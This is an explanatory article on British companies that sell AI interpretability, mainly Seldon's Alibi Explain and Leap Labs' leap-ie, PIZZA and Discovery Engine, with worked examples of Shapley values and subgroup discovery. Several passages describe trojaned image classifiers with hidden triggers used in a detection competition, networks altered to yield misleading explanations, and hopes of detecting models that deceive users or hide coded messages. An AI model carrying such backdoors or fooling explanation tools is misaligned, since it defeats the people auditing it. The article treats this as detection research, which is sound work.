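# Interpretability as a commercial product in Britain: Leap Labs, Seldon and the market for explaining AI models

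## What do British interpretability companies sell?

Interpretability covers any method for finding out what a trained AI model has learned or how it reaches its outputs. Businesses and regulators more often talk of explainability, meaning giving people reasons for a model's decisions. Several British companies, including Seldon and Leap Labs in London, have tried to turn interpretability research into software they can sell to other organisations.

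Seldon, which Alex Housley founded in 2014, sells software for running machine-learning models in live business systems. In May 2019 it released Alibi Explain, a library of methods for explaining the outputs of such models. Seldon had raised about $33 million by the time TrueFoundry, a startup that manages companies' AI workloads, bought it in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *TrueFoundry acquires MLOps pioneer Seldon AI to accelerate enterprise agentic AI* (2026).

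Leap Labs, which incorporated in the United States but works from London, said in 2023 that it was building a "universal interpretability engine" for all kinds of AI models. It now sells Disco, which searches a customer's table of data for patterns. Searches are free if the results go into a public gallery, while private searches use credits that cost ten cents each.

### How a model can be accurate and opaque

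A lender might want a model to help it approve or refuse loans. Each of its records of past loans contains some input variables (income, existing debts, years at the current address, the branch that took the application) and whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model until the risks it predicts fit those outcomes. The lender then tests the model on hold-out data, meaning loans that it kept out of training. If the borrowers with high predicted risks are mostly the ones who defaulted, the model is accurate, and nobody has needed to know how it calculates those risks.

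Finding out would be hard. If the model is a neural network, each application passes through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, with non-linear steps in between. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out that a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, too many for a person to follow. The lender owns the weights and could print them all, but it could not use the printout to explain a decision in terms of income and debts.

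A model can also be accurate for a bad reason. Another chapter of the textbook, *Goals of Interpretability*, discusses "Clever Hans" predictors, models that have learned a shortcut. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner. Suppose one of the lender's branches had a careless manager who lent to almost anyone. The branch code would then predict default well, both in the training data and in hold-out data from the same years. After the manager left, the model would still raise its risk estimate for everyone who applied there.

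One alternative to explanation software is to build only models that people can read. A short decision tree or a linear regression on a few variables needs no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", though they added that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often complex. Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that explanations added to an opaque model are often unreliable and can mislead, whereas an inherently interpretable model supplies an explanation faithful to what it computes. If every lender took her advice, there would be much less demand for explanation software. But models quickly become hard to read as they grow. Molnar would call a model "entirely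 interpretable" only if it is about as simple as a very short tree, and a regression with hundreds of variables makes sense only one coefficient at a time.

### Three questions, and who asks them

The natural customers for explanations of AI models are firms that make decisions about individuals and have to account for them, such as banks and insurers. When a lender's model refuses an applicant, the applicant, the lender's complaints staff and perhaps a regulator want to know why. British firms have had official advice on explaining such decisions in *Explaining decisions made with AI*, from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and The Alan Turing Institute. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. Seldon has customers in these industries. *TrueFoundry + Seldon* (Bajaj, 2026) lists banking, insurance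 and healthcare along with retail and telecoms, and SiliconANGLE names PayPal and the credit-reference company Experian. However, these firms bought a system for running models, and a customer list doesn't show how many of them cared about the explanations.

A scientist, by contrast, usually wants to find something in a dataset that people have missed. The model is only a means of doing this, and the scientist could throw it away afterwards. *Benchmarking the Discovery Engine* (Foxabbott, Tagade and colleagues, 2025) describes how Leap Labs' system trains a model on a table of data and then extracts patterns from it. A pattern here is a set of conditions on a few input variables under which the target (the column the scientist wants to understand) behaves unusually. In survey answers from 4,635 people in 55 countries, for instance, the system found that belief in climate change was especially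 low among people with very little trust in science who live in the countries most exposed to climate risk. The lender could ask for the same sort of finding, such as a group of well-paid borrowers who default more than anyone expected.

Using a model to draw conclusions about the world requires the extra assumption that the model's structure reflects the structure of the data. Molnar warns that several models may predict about equally well and still support different interpretations, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. A lender explaining a refusal can mostly ignore this problem because only one model made the decision, but a scientist has to check any pattern against data.

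The last question is whether the model itself can be trusted. The lender wants to know whether its model relies on the branch code and whether it will still work in a recession. Developers of powerful AI systems and safety researchers have the much larger question of how a system will behave in situations that nobody has tested. Leap Labs had these customers in mind at the start. In its launch post, the company promised to make failures easier to discover and, eventually, to put a safety-focused interpretability system "in the pipeline of every leading AI lab".

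The customers overlap. A bank employs both people who debug its models and people who answer complaints, and *Alibi Explain* (Klaise, Van Looveren and colleagues, 2021), the paper on Seldon's library, gives the variety of audiences as the reason for offering many methods instead of one. Still, the three questions have different buyers with different budgets. The founders of Leap expected a growing business to help alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, partly by creating jobs for alignment researchers. But a product that satisfies a complaints department may be of little use to someone checking an AI system for hidden aims, depending largely on which parts of the system its method examines.

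### Outside the model or inside it

A model-agnostic method makes few or no assumptions about a model's architecture and often uses only its inputs and outputs. For example, a lender can take a real application, raise the income by £5,000, run it through the model again and note how far the predicted risk falls. Molnar describes the general procedure: sample data, change them, get the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. In permutation importance, a simple example, the lender shuffles the income column so that applicants end up with other people's incomes, then measures how much the model's error grows. The more the error grows, the more the model relied on income.

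Klaise and colleagues write that a "black-box" method in Seldon's library needs only a function that returns predictions, while a "white-box" method needs the trained model. Black-box methods suit a company that sells explanations because it doesn't need to see the customer's model. The customer can also replace a neural network with a collection of decision trees and keep the same kind of explanation.

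White-box methods work on a network's weights and the values it computes between input and output. A researcher might search for the images that make one neuron respond most strongly, or trace how a small change in an input travels through the layers. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that interests alignment researchers most, tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. One of its tools, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the internal values into separate learned features.

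The extra access gives the customer knowledge of the model itself, which Molnar counts as the main strength of such methods. Testing from outside covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. If the loan model goes badly wrong for one rare combination of circumstances, a thousand ordinary test applications may never reveal it. The cause must be somewhere in the weights, though it may be hard to find. A method made for neural networks may also be useless on decision trees, which narrows the seller's market.

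Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan, while a global one describes what the model does across a whole dataset, usually on average. The two can seem to contradict each other when both are right. If one applicant in a hundred has been bankrupt, bankruptcy may rank near the bottom of a global list of variables and still be nearly the whole reason for a particular refusal. The refused applicant therefore needs a local explanation. A scientist usually wants to go beyond single cases, but an average over everybody can hide the interesting group. Leap's patterns fall between local and global, since each describes a subset of the rows.

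### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The best-known kind of local explanation is feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the input variables according to how much each contributed. Many products do this with the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for working out how players should share the cost of a service they use together. In the loan model, the input variables are the players and the predicted risk is the cost they share.

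Suppose the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 70%. The baseline risk, with nothing known about the applicant, is 30%, so there are 40 percentage points to explain. The risk is 50% with only the income known and 40% with only the debts known. Income's contribution depends on which fact is added first. If income is added first, it raises the risk from 30% to 50%, or 20 points. If debts are added first, income then raises the risk from 40% to 70%, or 30 points. Income's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over every order, which here is 25 points.

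| Order | Income adds | Debts add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Debts first | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 | 40 |

Income gets ½(20 + 30) = 25 points and debts get ½(10 + 20) = 15, which together make up the whole rise. Income alone adds 20 points and debts alone add 10, so 10 of the 40 points arise only from the combination. The Shapley value splits those 10 equally between income and debts, so the final figures don't show the combined effect. That would be a problem for a scientist looking for combinations, though an applicant may not mind.

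For any number of variables *n*, the Shapley value of variable *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other variables, |S| is the number of variables in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the variables in S are known. The factor with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the variables in S come before *i*. With two variables it is ½ each time, as in the table. With 20 variables there are already more than a million sets, so software estimates the answer. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, a widely used family of such estimates. One version, Kernel SHAP, is model-agnostic and works by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. Others are faster because they exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

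Lundberg and Lee also gave the method its strongest selling point, a proof that only one attribution of this additive form has three reasonable properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing variable gets nothing, and a variable's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the variable's contribution grows or stays the same whatever the other variables are.

The Shapley value is unique only once somebody has decided what "known" and "unknown" mean. The loan model can't run with the debts left blank, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several ways of filling the gap. The software can average the model's predictions over past applicants who had the same income, insert debts from applicants drawn at random, or use the debts of one fixed reference applicant. Each choice gives a different v(S), and so a different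 Shapley value, for the same model and the same person.

In the loan example, suppose the software averages over past applicants with exactly matching values, and this applicant is in the data with an income and a debt figure that nobody else shares. Either number is then enough to identify the applicant, so learning it moves the risk straight from 30% to 70%. Whichever variable comes first gets all 40 points and the other gets none. Averaged over the two orders, income and debts get 20 points each, instead of the earlier 25 and 15. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this equal split occurs whenever all the values are unique, however unequally the model treats the variables. Grouping similar applicants together reduces the effect, but then somebody has to decide how similar applicants must be to share a group.

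Averaging over matching cases can also give credit to a variable that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a simple linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from data on 442 patients. The model did not use seven of the ten input variables, but this version of the Shapley value gave those seven non-zero attributions. Replacing missing values with those of a fixed reference patient correctly gave them zero. A lender could likewise train a model that does not use an applicant's sex and then produce an explanation in which her sex counted against her.

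A firm that buys feature attribution is buying some of the vendor's decisions as well as the calculations. Molnar thinks SHAP may be a poor choice for justifying high-stakes decisions, because its attributions are themselves a kind of model on top of the model. In the checklist in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, the ICO asks firms that use such tools to recognise that these tools do not give a full picture of an opaque model, and to make that clear to the people whose cases are decided using it.

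## What did Leap Labs first try to sell, and why did it change course?

Leap Labs' first product was leap-ie, a Python package that generated pictures of what an image classifier had learned. The company released the first version in September 2023 and the last in June 2024. By August 2024 it described itself as a team that speeds up scientific discovery.

### From pathology slides to a startup

Jessica Rumbelow, who founded Leap Laboratories (Leap Labs) with Jugal Patel, applied deep learning to pathology at the University of St Andrews while finishing a PhD on model-agnostic interpretability. The company traces its story to 2019, when she began to wonder what her pathology models had learned from their training data. The existing methods for finding out disappointed her, so she started developing her own. According to Summify's *Automating Scientific Discovery*, a machine-made summary of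 an interview with her, one model could identify immune cells in a way that human pathologists could neither understand nor copy.

AI safety researchers knew her instead for helping to discover what people now call glitch tokens. She joined MATS, a training programme for people entering the field, in autumn 2022, and made the discovery with another MATS scholar, Matthew Watkins, in January 2023. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a few odd ones, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", made OpenAI's GPT models behave very strangely. MATS's *Jessica Rumbelow* notes that Vice News covered the discovery, and the company says the attention helped her raise money.

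Leap Labs' first funding was philanthropic. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page *Jessica Rumbelow* records a $195,000 grant on 14 April 2023, which the fund's team made while working for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety research. Rumbelow proposed to automate interpretability methods for many kinds of model and to fund long-term research through commercial uses. On an undated page, Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, says it recommended a further $230,000, mainly on the advice of an outside technical adviser.

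The venture capital is harder to confirm. The company database behind Extruct's *Leap Laboratories Analysis* lists a $3.0 million seed round led by the investment firm Speedinvest, dated 1 January 2023. The date is doubtful because it is more than three months before Rumbelow got a grant to start the organisation. MATS calls the company VC-funded, and Speedinvest's job board has a page for it, *Leap Labs*, so Speedinvest probably did invest. Neither gives an amount, so the database is the only source for the $3.0 million.

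There is also a British company, which CorpSignals' *Leap Laboratories Ltd* lists as registered in London on 23 February 2023, with three employees and current assets of £26,860. Since Leap is legally an American company, this is probably a local subsidiary, and its small current assets are a poor guide to how much the whole business had raised. At one point the team had four people, who worked together in the London office three or more days a week, and it was hiring there and in San Francisco.

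### Five aims and a price list to follow

Leap Labs set out five aims in its launch post. The first was to grow interpretability and AI safety as a business, by scaling quickly and by hiring and training researchers. The second was to slow down powerful general-purpose systems, by publicly attacking them and showing how fragile they were. The third, which the company called "an important side quest", was to speed up narrow systems that could advance science. At least one reader objected that such research could advance AI capabilities as well as safety. The fourth was to have its methods used in government audits of AI models, which Leap expected to begin, if only to check for bias. The fifth was to make interpretability a default part of all AI development, ending with the safety-focused system that Leap hoped to place in every leading lab.

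One product could in principle have served all five aims. An engine that took in any model and returned a readable account of what the model had learned would help auditors and biologists as well as safety teams. The founders tentatively planned to charge for access to the engine through an API, with free or subsidised access for some researchers. They also considered making the code open source and selling a hosted version.

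### How leap-ie drew a prototype

A user of leap-ie signed up for a key, installed the package and gave it a trained image classifier with a list of its classes. Leap Labs' documentation, *Leap Interpretability Engine*, gives the example of a model that diagnoses cancer from biopsy slides. The model should use the shape of the cells, but if laboratories had marked the malignant slides differently from the others, it could have learned to use the markings instead, the same fault as with the lender's branch code. Testing the model on more slides from the same laboratories wouldn't reveal the fault.

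The package therefore used no slides at all. It made a prototype, a synthetic image that the model assigns as strongly as possible to one class, such as "malignant". The search began with a blank image or random noise. At each step the software shifted, rotated and rescaled the image at random, ran it through the model, and worked out how a small change to each pixel would alter the score for "malignant". Then it nudged every pixel in the direction that raised the score. By default it repeated this up to 1,500 times. As a formula, it looked for the image

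x̂ = arg max over x of { E_T[ h_c(T(x)) ] − λ R(x) }

where h_c is the model's raw score for class *c* (the logit, before the model converts its scores into probabilities), T is a random transformation and E_T is the average over such transformations. R(x) grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much those differences count.

Both additions are meant to keep the search from producing images that look like static to a person. A neural network will often give such an image a very high score because a precise arrangement of pixels happens to raise the values that determine the score. Rotating or shifting the image tends to break that arrangement, whereas a real shape survives. The second term, the penalty on high-frequency patterns, lowers the score of speckled images.

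The choice of λ can determine which image the user sees. Suppose a speckled image scores 12 for "malignant" and has a roughness R of 5, while a smooth image of a misshapen cell scores 10 and has a roughness of 1. The speckled image ranks higher when λ is 0, by 12 to 10, but the smooth one ranks higher when λ is 1, by 9 to 7.

Leap built two further tools on the prototype. The first measured entanglement, Leap's name for the extent to which other classes shared learned features with the class in the picture. A model that classifies animals will have some entanglement between cats and dogs, since both have fur, but an overlap that makes no sense to an expert is a sign of likely mistakes. The second tool, feature isolation, marked the parts of the image responsible for the entanglement. If the cancer model had a second class for benign tumours, and feature isolation marked a patch of ink as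 common to both classes, a pathologist would know that something was wrong. Users could also run feature isolation on a real slide to see which parts of it led to the diagnosis, much like feature attribution but with regions of an image instead of input variables.

Leap called its approach model-agnostic, and leap-ie accepted many different network designs. But it needed access to the model itself, because its search traced the score back through the network to the pixels. In Seldon's terms, leap-ie was a white-box method. It could not handle a decision tree or a model available only through an API.

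### Did the prototypes show what a model had learned?

Tagade and Rumbelow published the company's own tests in *Prototype Generation* (2023), in the same month as the first release. They were answering a criticism from Geirhos and colleagues, who had found earlier that year that pictures of this kind set off quite different activity inside a network than real photographs of the same class do. A person who studied the pictures might therefore learn little about how the network treats photographs.

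Tagade and Rumbelow tested their prototypes for this fault on two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1, using 11 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each class, they averaged the network's internal values over 100 photographs. They then ranked the values at each layer by size and measured how closely the prototype's ranking matched the ranking for the average, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. For comparison, they did the same with individual photographs.

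| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of a different class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

On this measure, the prototypes were a little more typical of their class than real photographs. The prototype was also closer to the average in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of InceptionV1's 223 on a second measure, which was based on the size of the values as well as their order.

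The prototypes also scored far higher than pictures made by an older method (0.54 against 0.31 for a flute, for instance), but that comparison overstates their advantage. Tagade and Rumbelow had picked their random transformations by trying 125 combinations on the goldfish class and keeping the one with the highest similarity score. Nobody had tuned the older method for that score. Goldfish wasn't among the 11 test classes, so the tuning seems to carry over to other classes.

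A user cares more about whether a prototype can predict a mistake. Tagade and Rumbelow tried this with ResNet-18. Its prototype for "academic gown" prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they guessed that the model would do worse on dark-skinned people in gowns. They collected 50 pictures of each group from the internet, and the model got 72.5% right for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. The direction fits the guess, but the test was too small to settle it. With 50 pictures in each group, a gap at least that wide would turn up by chance nearly one time in five even if the model treated both groups alike. (The count can't be exactly 50, either, since 72.5% of 50 isn't a whole number.)

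Their other guess had a clearer result. The prototype for "mortarboard", the flat academic cap, had a much fainter face than the one for "academic gown". They predicted that adding a face to a picture of a mortarboard would make the model detect a gown. Accuracy fell from 92.3% without a face to 70.5% with one, and the average probability that the model assigned to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25, although none of the pictures contained a gown. Leap wanted to sell findings like this, in which somebody had spotted a specific, surprising weakness from the model alone. But a customer couldn't work out from two guesses about two related classes how often a suspicious-looking prototype is a false alarm.

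A tougher test followed in 2024, in a competition that the organisers and entrants described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The organisers used an image classifier with trojans, hidden rules that make a model give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. A spoon in the image, for example, made the network answer "lawn mower" about a quarter of the time. Because the organisers knew the triggers, they could tell for certain whether an interpretability method had found them.

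Four of the triggers were secret. Tagade and Rumbelow identified the spoon, a carrot and a chair, but mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree. That was a respectable result, though two of the other four entries identified all the secret triggers.

The problems they reported with their method matter more than the score. They had to drop the objective in the formula above because maximising a class's score tended to bring out its strong, ordinary features and hide subtler ones such as trojans. The replacement objective had the same tendency. To catch trojans reliably, they would probably have to make more images at a time and carefully tune a setting that pushes the images to differ from each other, which "may render prototype generation challenging to use for trojan detection at scale".

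This is a serious limitation for the cancer example too. A model that relied mostly on cell shape and only sometimes on laboratory markings could produce a prototype full of convincing cells, which would falsely reassure the pathologist. The problem is worse for safety researchers, who are often looking for behaviour that a model rarely shows. Someone may also be trying to hide that behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues had shown that people can alter a network to produce misleading pictures without changing its ordinary decisions, and Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledged that they had not dealt with this.

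### Tuning by eye

Leap had promised to be stricter than others about hyperparameters, the settings a person chooses before running an algorithm. The founders wrote in the launch post that these "should always be theoretically motivated". They thought the worst practice was adjusting a method until the result "looks sensible to humans".

Users of leap-ie had to do much the same. Leap advised them to raise the frequency penalty, the λ in the formula, if their prototypes were noisy and to lower it if they were blurry. The right value depended on the model's design and was hard to predict, so users might want to experiment. "It's a bit like focussing a microscope", the company explained. But someone focusing a microscope can tell when the object on the slide is sharp, whereas a leap-ie user doesn't know what the model has learned. If they keep adjusting λ until they see a plausible cancer cell,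 they may have removed the evidence that the model was using something else. The documentation also gives the default value as 0 in one place and 1 in another, and in the earlier example 0 produces the speckle and 1 produces the cell.

The founders had made two other promises about their methods. One was that results would not depend on the random starting point. By default, leap-ie started from the same blank image every time, which made results repeatable but didn't show that a different starting image would have produced the same result. The package had an option meant to remove any bias from the starting image by first finding one equally far from every class, but Leap left it switched off because it took longer.

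The other promise was to assume as little as possible about the type of model and data, but leap-ie supported only image classifiers. The leading labs that Leap hoped to supply were by then best known for language models, which leap-ie could not examine.

This was an early product, and the company told users so, congratulating them on being "a very early adopter". In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow had also tried to choose their transformations by measurement rather than by looks, but the measurement barely separated the best candidates. The top five combinations scored between 0.560 and 0.564, although some rotated the image by up to 30 degrees and the winner by up to 180. A search like that can find settings that work, but it doesn't explain why they work, which the founders had said they would do.

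### PIZZA, a free tool for language models

Leap did make a tool for language models, but it gave the tool away. On 4 August 2024, Rumbelow announced *PIZZA* (2024), an open-source library for finding which parts of a prompt led to a model's answer. The name stands for "Prompt Input Z? Zonal Attribution", an acronym the team admitted was forced.

PIZZA works entirely from outside the model. It removes or replaces one or more tokens in the prompt, runs the model again and measures how much the answer changes. It can measure the fall in the probability of the original answer, or the change in meaning, which it estimates by converting both answers into lists of numbers (embeddings) and comparing them. Tokens get high scores if removing or replacing them changes the answer a lot.

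In Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?*, the post that introduced the library, the team tried it on a question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and the model has to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. The pieces of "pencils" scored only 0.09 each, while "word", in the instruction "Answer in 1 word", scored 0.31. The team wrote that the instruction had mattered more than the contents of the box, though their figures don't quite show this, since "apple" had the highest score, 0.36. Still, they used the scores to choose which part of the prompt to change, and got a better answer after changing the instruction.

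Asking the model again for every token gets expensive, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 1,000 extra answers. PIZZA can also use hierarchical perturbation, a method that Rumbelow presented in a prize-winning poster in 2022. The method first alters large overlapping chunks of the prompt, then splits up only the chunks that made a difference. If a tenth of the prompt matters, this takes a fraction of the usual number of answers, but with badly chosen settings it can take four or more times the usual number.

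PIZZA comes closer than leap-ie to the model-agnostic ideal, because it needs no access to a model's weights and should keep working with future model designs. Leap could not see how closed models such as GPT-4 split text into tokens, so it used the tokeniser from the much older GPT-2 and warned that this could hide important details. Rumbelow hoped that unusual patterns of scores might one day reveal when a model was hallucinating, deceiving its user or hiding coded messages in ordinary text. These were suggestions for other people's research, and no experiments yet supported them. The team also noted that the accuracy of the scores is hard to test, because nobody knows the true answer.

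### The turn to science

The same post contains the earliest dated sign of the new business, describing the team as people who "use AI interpretability to accelerate scientific discovery from data". The release history of the old product, leap-ie, fits with a change in the first half of 2024. Piwheels' *leap-ie* (2023), a page in an archive of Python packages, lists 40 versions, 33 of them released between 7 September and 22 December 2023 and only seven in 2024, the last on 4 June. Leap was therefore still maintaining leap-ie two months before the post, and the two lines of work may well have overlapped.

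The idea was much older. It goes back to the model that recognised immune cells, and it appeared in the launch post as the side quest. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow had already suggested training a model on a task that people cannot do, then using interpretability to find the patterns it had learned from the data. They planned to try prototypes on tables of data next. Disco, Leap's current product, carries out a version of that plan.

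By 2025 the side project had become Leap's whole business. Leap entered a startup contest at the AI Conference with a pitch that did not mention AI safety. It claimed two new discoveries, 11 collaborations in various sciences and "first industry pilot negotiations". It planned to start with materials science and agricultural biology, the latter partly as a way into the pharmaceutical market. The collaborations suggest that scientists were willing to share their data and time, but more than two years after its launch grant, Leap was still looking for its first industrial customer for the new product.

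Leap's founders have given reasons for going into science. Rumbelow has said she most wants faster scientific discovery from AI, and the contest pitch adds a commercial argument, that research departments lose enormous sums on failed experiments because they can't fully explore the data they already have. But these reasons don't explain why Leap stopped developing leap-ie, and the company leaves that out of its accounts of its own history.

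Any further explanation for the change is inference. Poor sales are an obvious possibility, but there are no sales figures to check. Technical limits have better support as an explanation, because Tagade and Rumbelow themselves reported that prototypes tended to miss subtle features and needed careful tuning. A customer who wanted to be sure that a medical model was safe would have found that hard to accept. Investors may also have pressed for the change, but without a reliable date for the seed round, it is unclear whether the money came before the change or because of it.

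Moving to science also made the engineering easier. To sell leap-ie, the company had to cope with whatever model a customer brought, but with a table of scientific data Leap can train the model itself and choose a design that suits its methods. A scientist who doubts a pattern can also test it on new data, whereas leap-ie's customers had no independent way to check the picture it produced.

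## How does Leap Labs' Discovery Engine get findings out of a dataset?

Leap described the Discovery Engine in two papers in 2025 and now sells it as Disco. To look for patterns in a table, the engine first trains a model on the data. The customer picks the target, which for the lender would be whether each borrower defaulted.

### Cleaning the table and choosing a model

Real tables are messy, with some borrowers' incomes left blank and other borrowers listed twice. Foxabbott and colleagues list the repairs that the system makes before training: it fills in missing values, removes duplicates and outliers, converts words such as branch names into numbers, and puts the columns on comparable scales. It chooses these repairs using rules of thumb based on the data's statistics, and nobody has to check them. This saves scientists a lot of tedious work, but it can also remove something interesting.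 An income of £4 million may be a typing error or may belong to a very rich borrower, and the software can't check which.

The system then trains several kinds of model, some of them ensembles of decision trees and others neural networks. Among the ensembles, a random forest averages the predictions of many trees, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The software tunes each model's settings, uses hold-out data to catch any that have memorised their training rows, and keeps the one that predicts best.

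Leap trains every model from scratch, using only the customer's data. Its 2025 post *scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* explains that a model pre-trained on other data could introduce patterns that aren't in the customer's table. *The Discovery Engine* (2025), Leap's original paper on the system, says the method needs only hundreds of rows, which would suit sciences where each row is an expensive experiment. Leap admits in the post that the method depends entirely on the quality of the customer's data.

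The company tends to describe this work as interpreting neural networks, but tree ensembles gave the best predictions on three of the five published datasets that Foxabbott and colleagues re-analysed, and neural networks on the other two. The next step in the analysis therefore has to work on tree ensembles as well.

### What a pattern is

Suppose the table has *n* rows, and *y* is the target. A pattern P picks a few input variables and sets a condition on each: a range of numbers or dates, or a set of categories. The matching rows, S(P), are those that meet every condition. Two numbers then describe the pattern:

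support(P) = |S(P)| / n

effect(P) = (mean of y over S(P)) − (mean of y over all rows)

For a yes-or-no target such as default, *y* is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so the mean is the share of borrowers who defaulted. Foxabbott and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers changes in the target's variance, so it would include a group of borrowers whose losses were unusually hard to predict.

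Leap Laboratories' *discovery-engine*, a file of instructions for AI agents, includes an example from a table of 5,012 crop yields. When humidity was between 72% and 89% and wind speed was below 12 km/h, yields averaged 8.7 tonnes per hectare, against 6.5 overall. That is a rise of 2.2 tonnes, or 34%. The conditions matched 847 rows, so the support, or share of rows that match, is 16.9%. Disco gives the effect size as 0.34, and Leap tells agents in the same file that this number is in the units of the target. An agent that followed the instructions would therefore report a gain of 0.34 tonnes per hectare instead of 2.2.

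Patterns are most useful when input variables interact. In hepatitis data, for instance, Foxabbott and colleagues found that a certain range of one liver enzyme was associated with a lower risk of infection in general but a much higher risk in patients with high levels of another enzyme. A list of the most important variables would not show that reversal.

They also separate "discoveries", which have strong support in the data, from "hypotheses", which are patterns the model extrapolates, as suggestions for further research. If the lender has 300 well-paid borrowers with very large debts, and many of them defaulted, the pattern is a discovery. If it has only two such borrowers but the model predicts a high risk for anyone like them, the pattern is a hypothesis.

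Hypotheses might be the more exciting half of the output because they suggest what to study next, but they depend heavily on the type of model. Once a borrower's debts exceed the largest in the training data, a tree ensemble predicts the same risk however much larger they get, while a neural network may keep predicting higher risk. None of the existing loans involve debts that large, so they can't be used to check which prediction is right.

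In Disco's documentation, Leap promises to test every pattern on hold-out data but doesn't mention this distinction. The fields that describe a pattern have no label for it either.

### The step Leap keeps to itself

Leap has not published how it gets from a trained model to a list of patterns. Foxabbott and colleagues write only of "novel techniques". *Disco*, a copy of Leap's documentation in the software directory Glama, uses the phrase "interpretability techniques" for the same step. Customers can't find out from the code, because the Python package they install only uploads the table and collects the results, while the analysis runs on Leap's servers.

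Other researchers have published many ways to do something similar. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a paper on turning neural networks into logical rules, divides the earlier methods into two families. "Pedagogical" methods imitate the network using only its inputs and outputs. For example, the lender could invent thousands of applicants, get the network's prediction for each, and fit a short decision tree to those predictions. "Decompositional" methods go through the network layer by layer, using its weights to find the ranges of values that lead to each output, then translate those ranges into conditions on the input variables. They usually work only on very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of variables.

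Zohreh Shams, one of Foxabbott's co-authors at Leap, had worked on decompositional rule extraction. She was an author of *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) and the first author of an earlier paper on extracting rules from healthcare data. Leap therefore had the expertise, but that is weak evidence of how its product works. A method that reads only a network's layers could not have handled the tree ensembles that won on three of the five datasets, and neither could leap-ie's prototypes. Leap must have either a method that works on any model or different methods for different models.

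The secrecy matters less than it would have with leap-ie, because a scientist can check a pattern in a spreadsheet by filtering the rows and averaging the target. A commenter on *scientific discovery in the age of artificial intelligence* objected that such research assumes that the interpretation reflects the model and that the model reflects reality, and doubted both. Testing patterns on hold-out data resolves most of the first doubt. If Leap's software misreads the model, the resulting pattern will usually fail the test, and if it passes anyway, the misreading has done no harm.

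The second doubt is harder to remove. Humid, windless fields may be the ones in sheltered valleys with the best soil. The pattern would then hold in every row Leap kept back, but a farmer who put up windbreaks would gain nothing. Scientists also have no way to tell what the search missed.

### Subgroup discovery, the older way

Data miners have been looking for rules of this form since the 1990s, a task they call subgroup discovery. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces the task to work by Klösgen and Wrobel. The aim is to find parts of a dataset where the target behaves differently from how it behaves overall, so what Leap calls patterns are subgroups.

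The simplest version needs no trained model. Suppose the lender has 20 input variables and cuts each into ten ranges, which gives 200 possible conditions. There are 19,000 ways to combine two conditions on different variables and about 1.1 million ways to combine three. A computer can try them all and calculate the support and effect of each. With five conditions there are about 1.6 billion combinations, so the software has to search selectively. It may skip groups of rules that cannot beat the best one so far, or build rules greedily, adding whichever condition helps most at each step.

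The software must also rank the results, because small groups can have extreme averages by luck, while large groups can't differ much from the whole. One classic score multiplies support (the group's share of the data) by effect (the difference between its average and the overall average). Suppose 10% of all borrowers default. A group with 5% of the borrowers and a default rate of 50% scores 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020. A group with 30% of the borrowers and a default rate of 18% scores 0.30 × 0.08 = 0.024 and ranks higher, although most lenders would rather know about the first group. Yang and colleagues prefer to let the user set a minimum group size, then search for the most unusual group above it. Leap does not say how Disco balances size against effect.

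A trained model could help find combinations that a greedy search misses. For example, if young borrowers with large loans and old borrowers with small loans default 20% of the time, nobody else defaults, and the four combinations of age and loan size are equally common, then the default rate is 10% for each age group and each loan size. A search that starts with single conditions would find no difference to follow up, while a flexible model can learn the combination. Testing every pair of conditions would also find it, so the model's advantage should lie mainly in longer rules. A model may also be less affected by noise, since it learns from neighbouring rows as well as from those in one narrow group.

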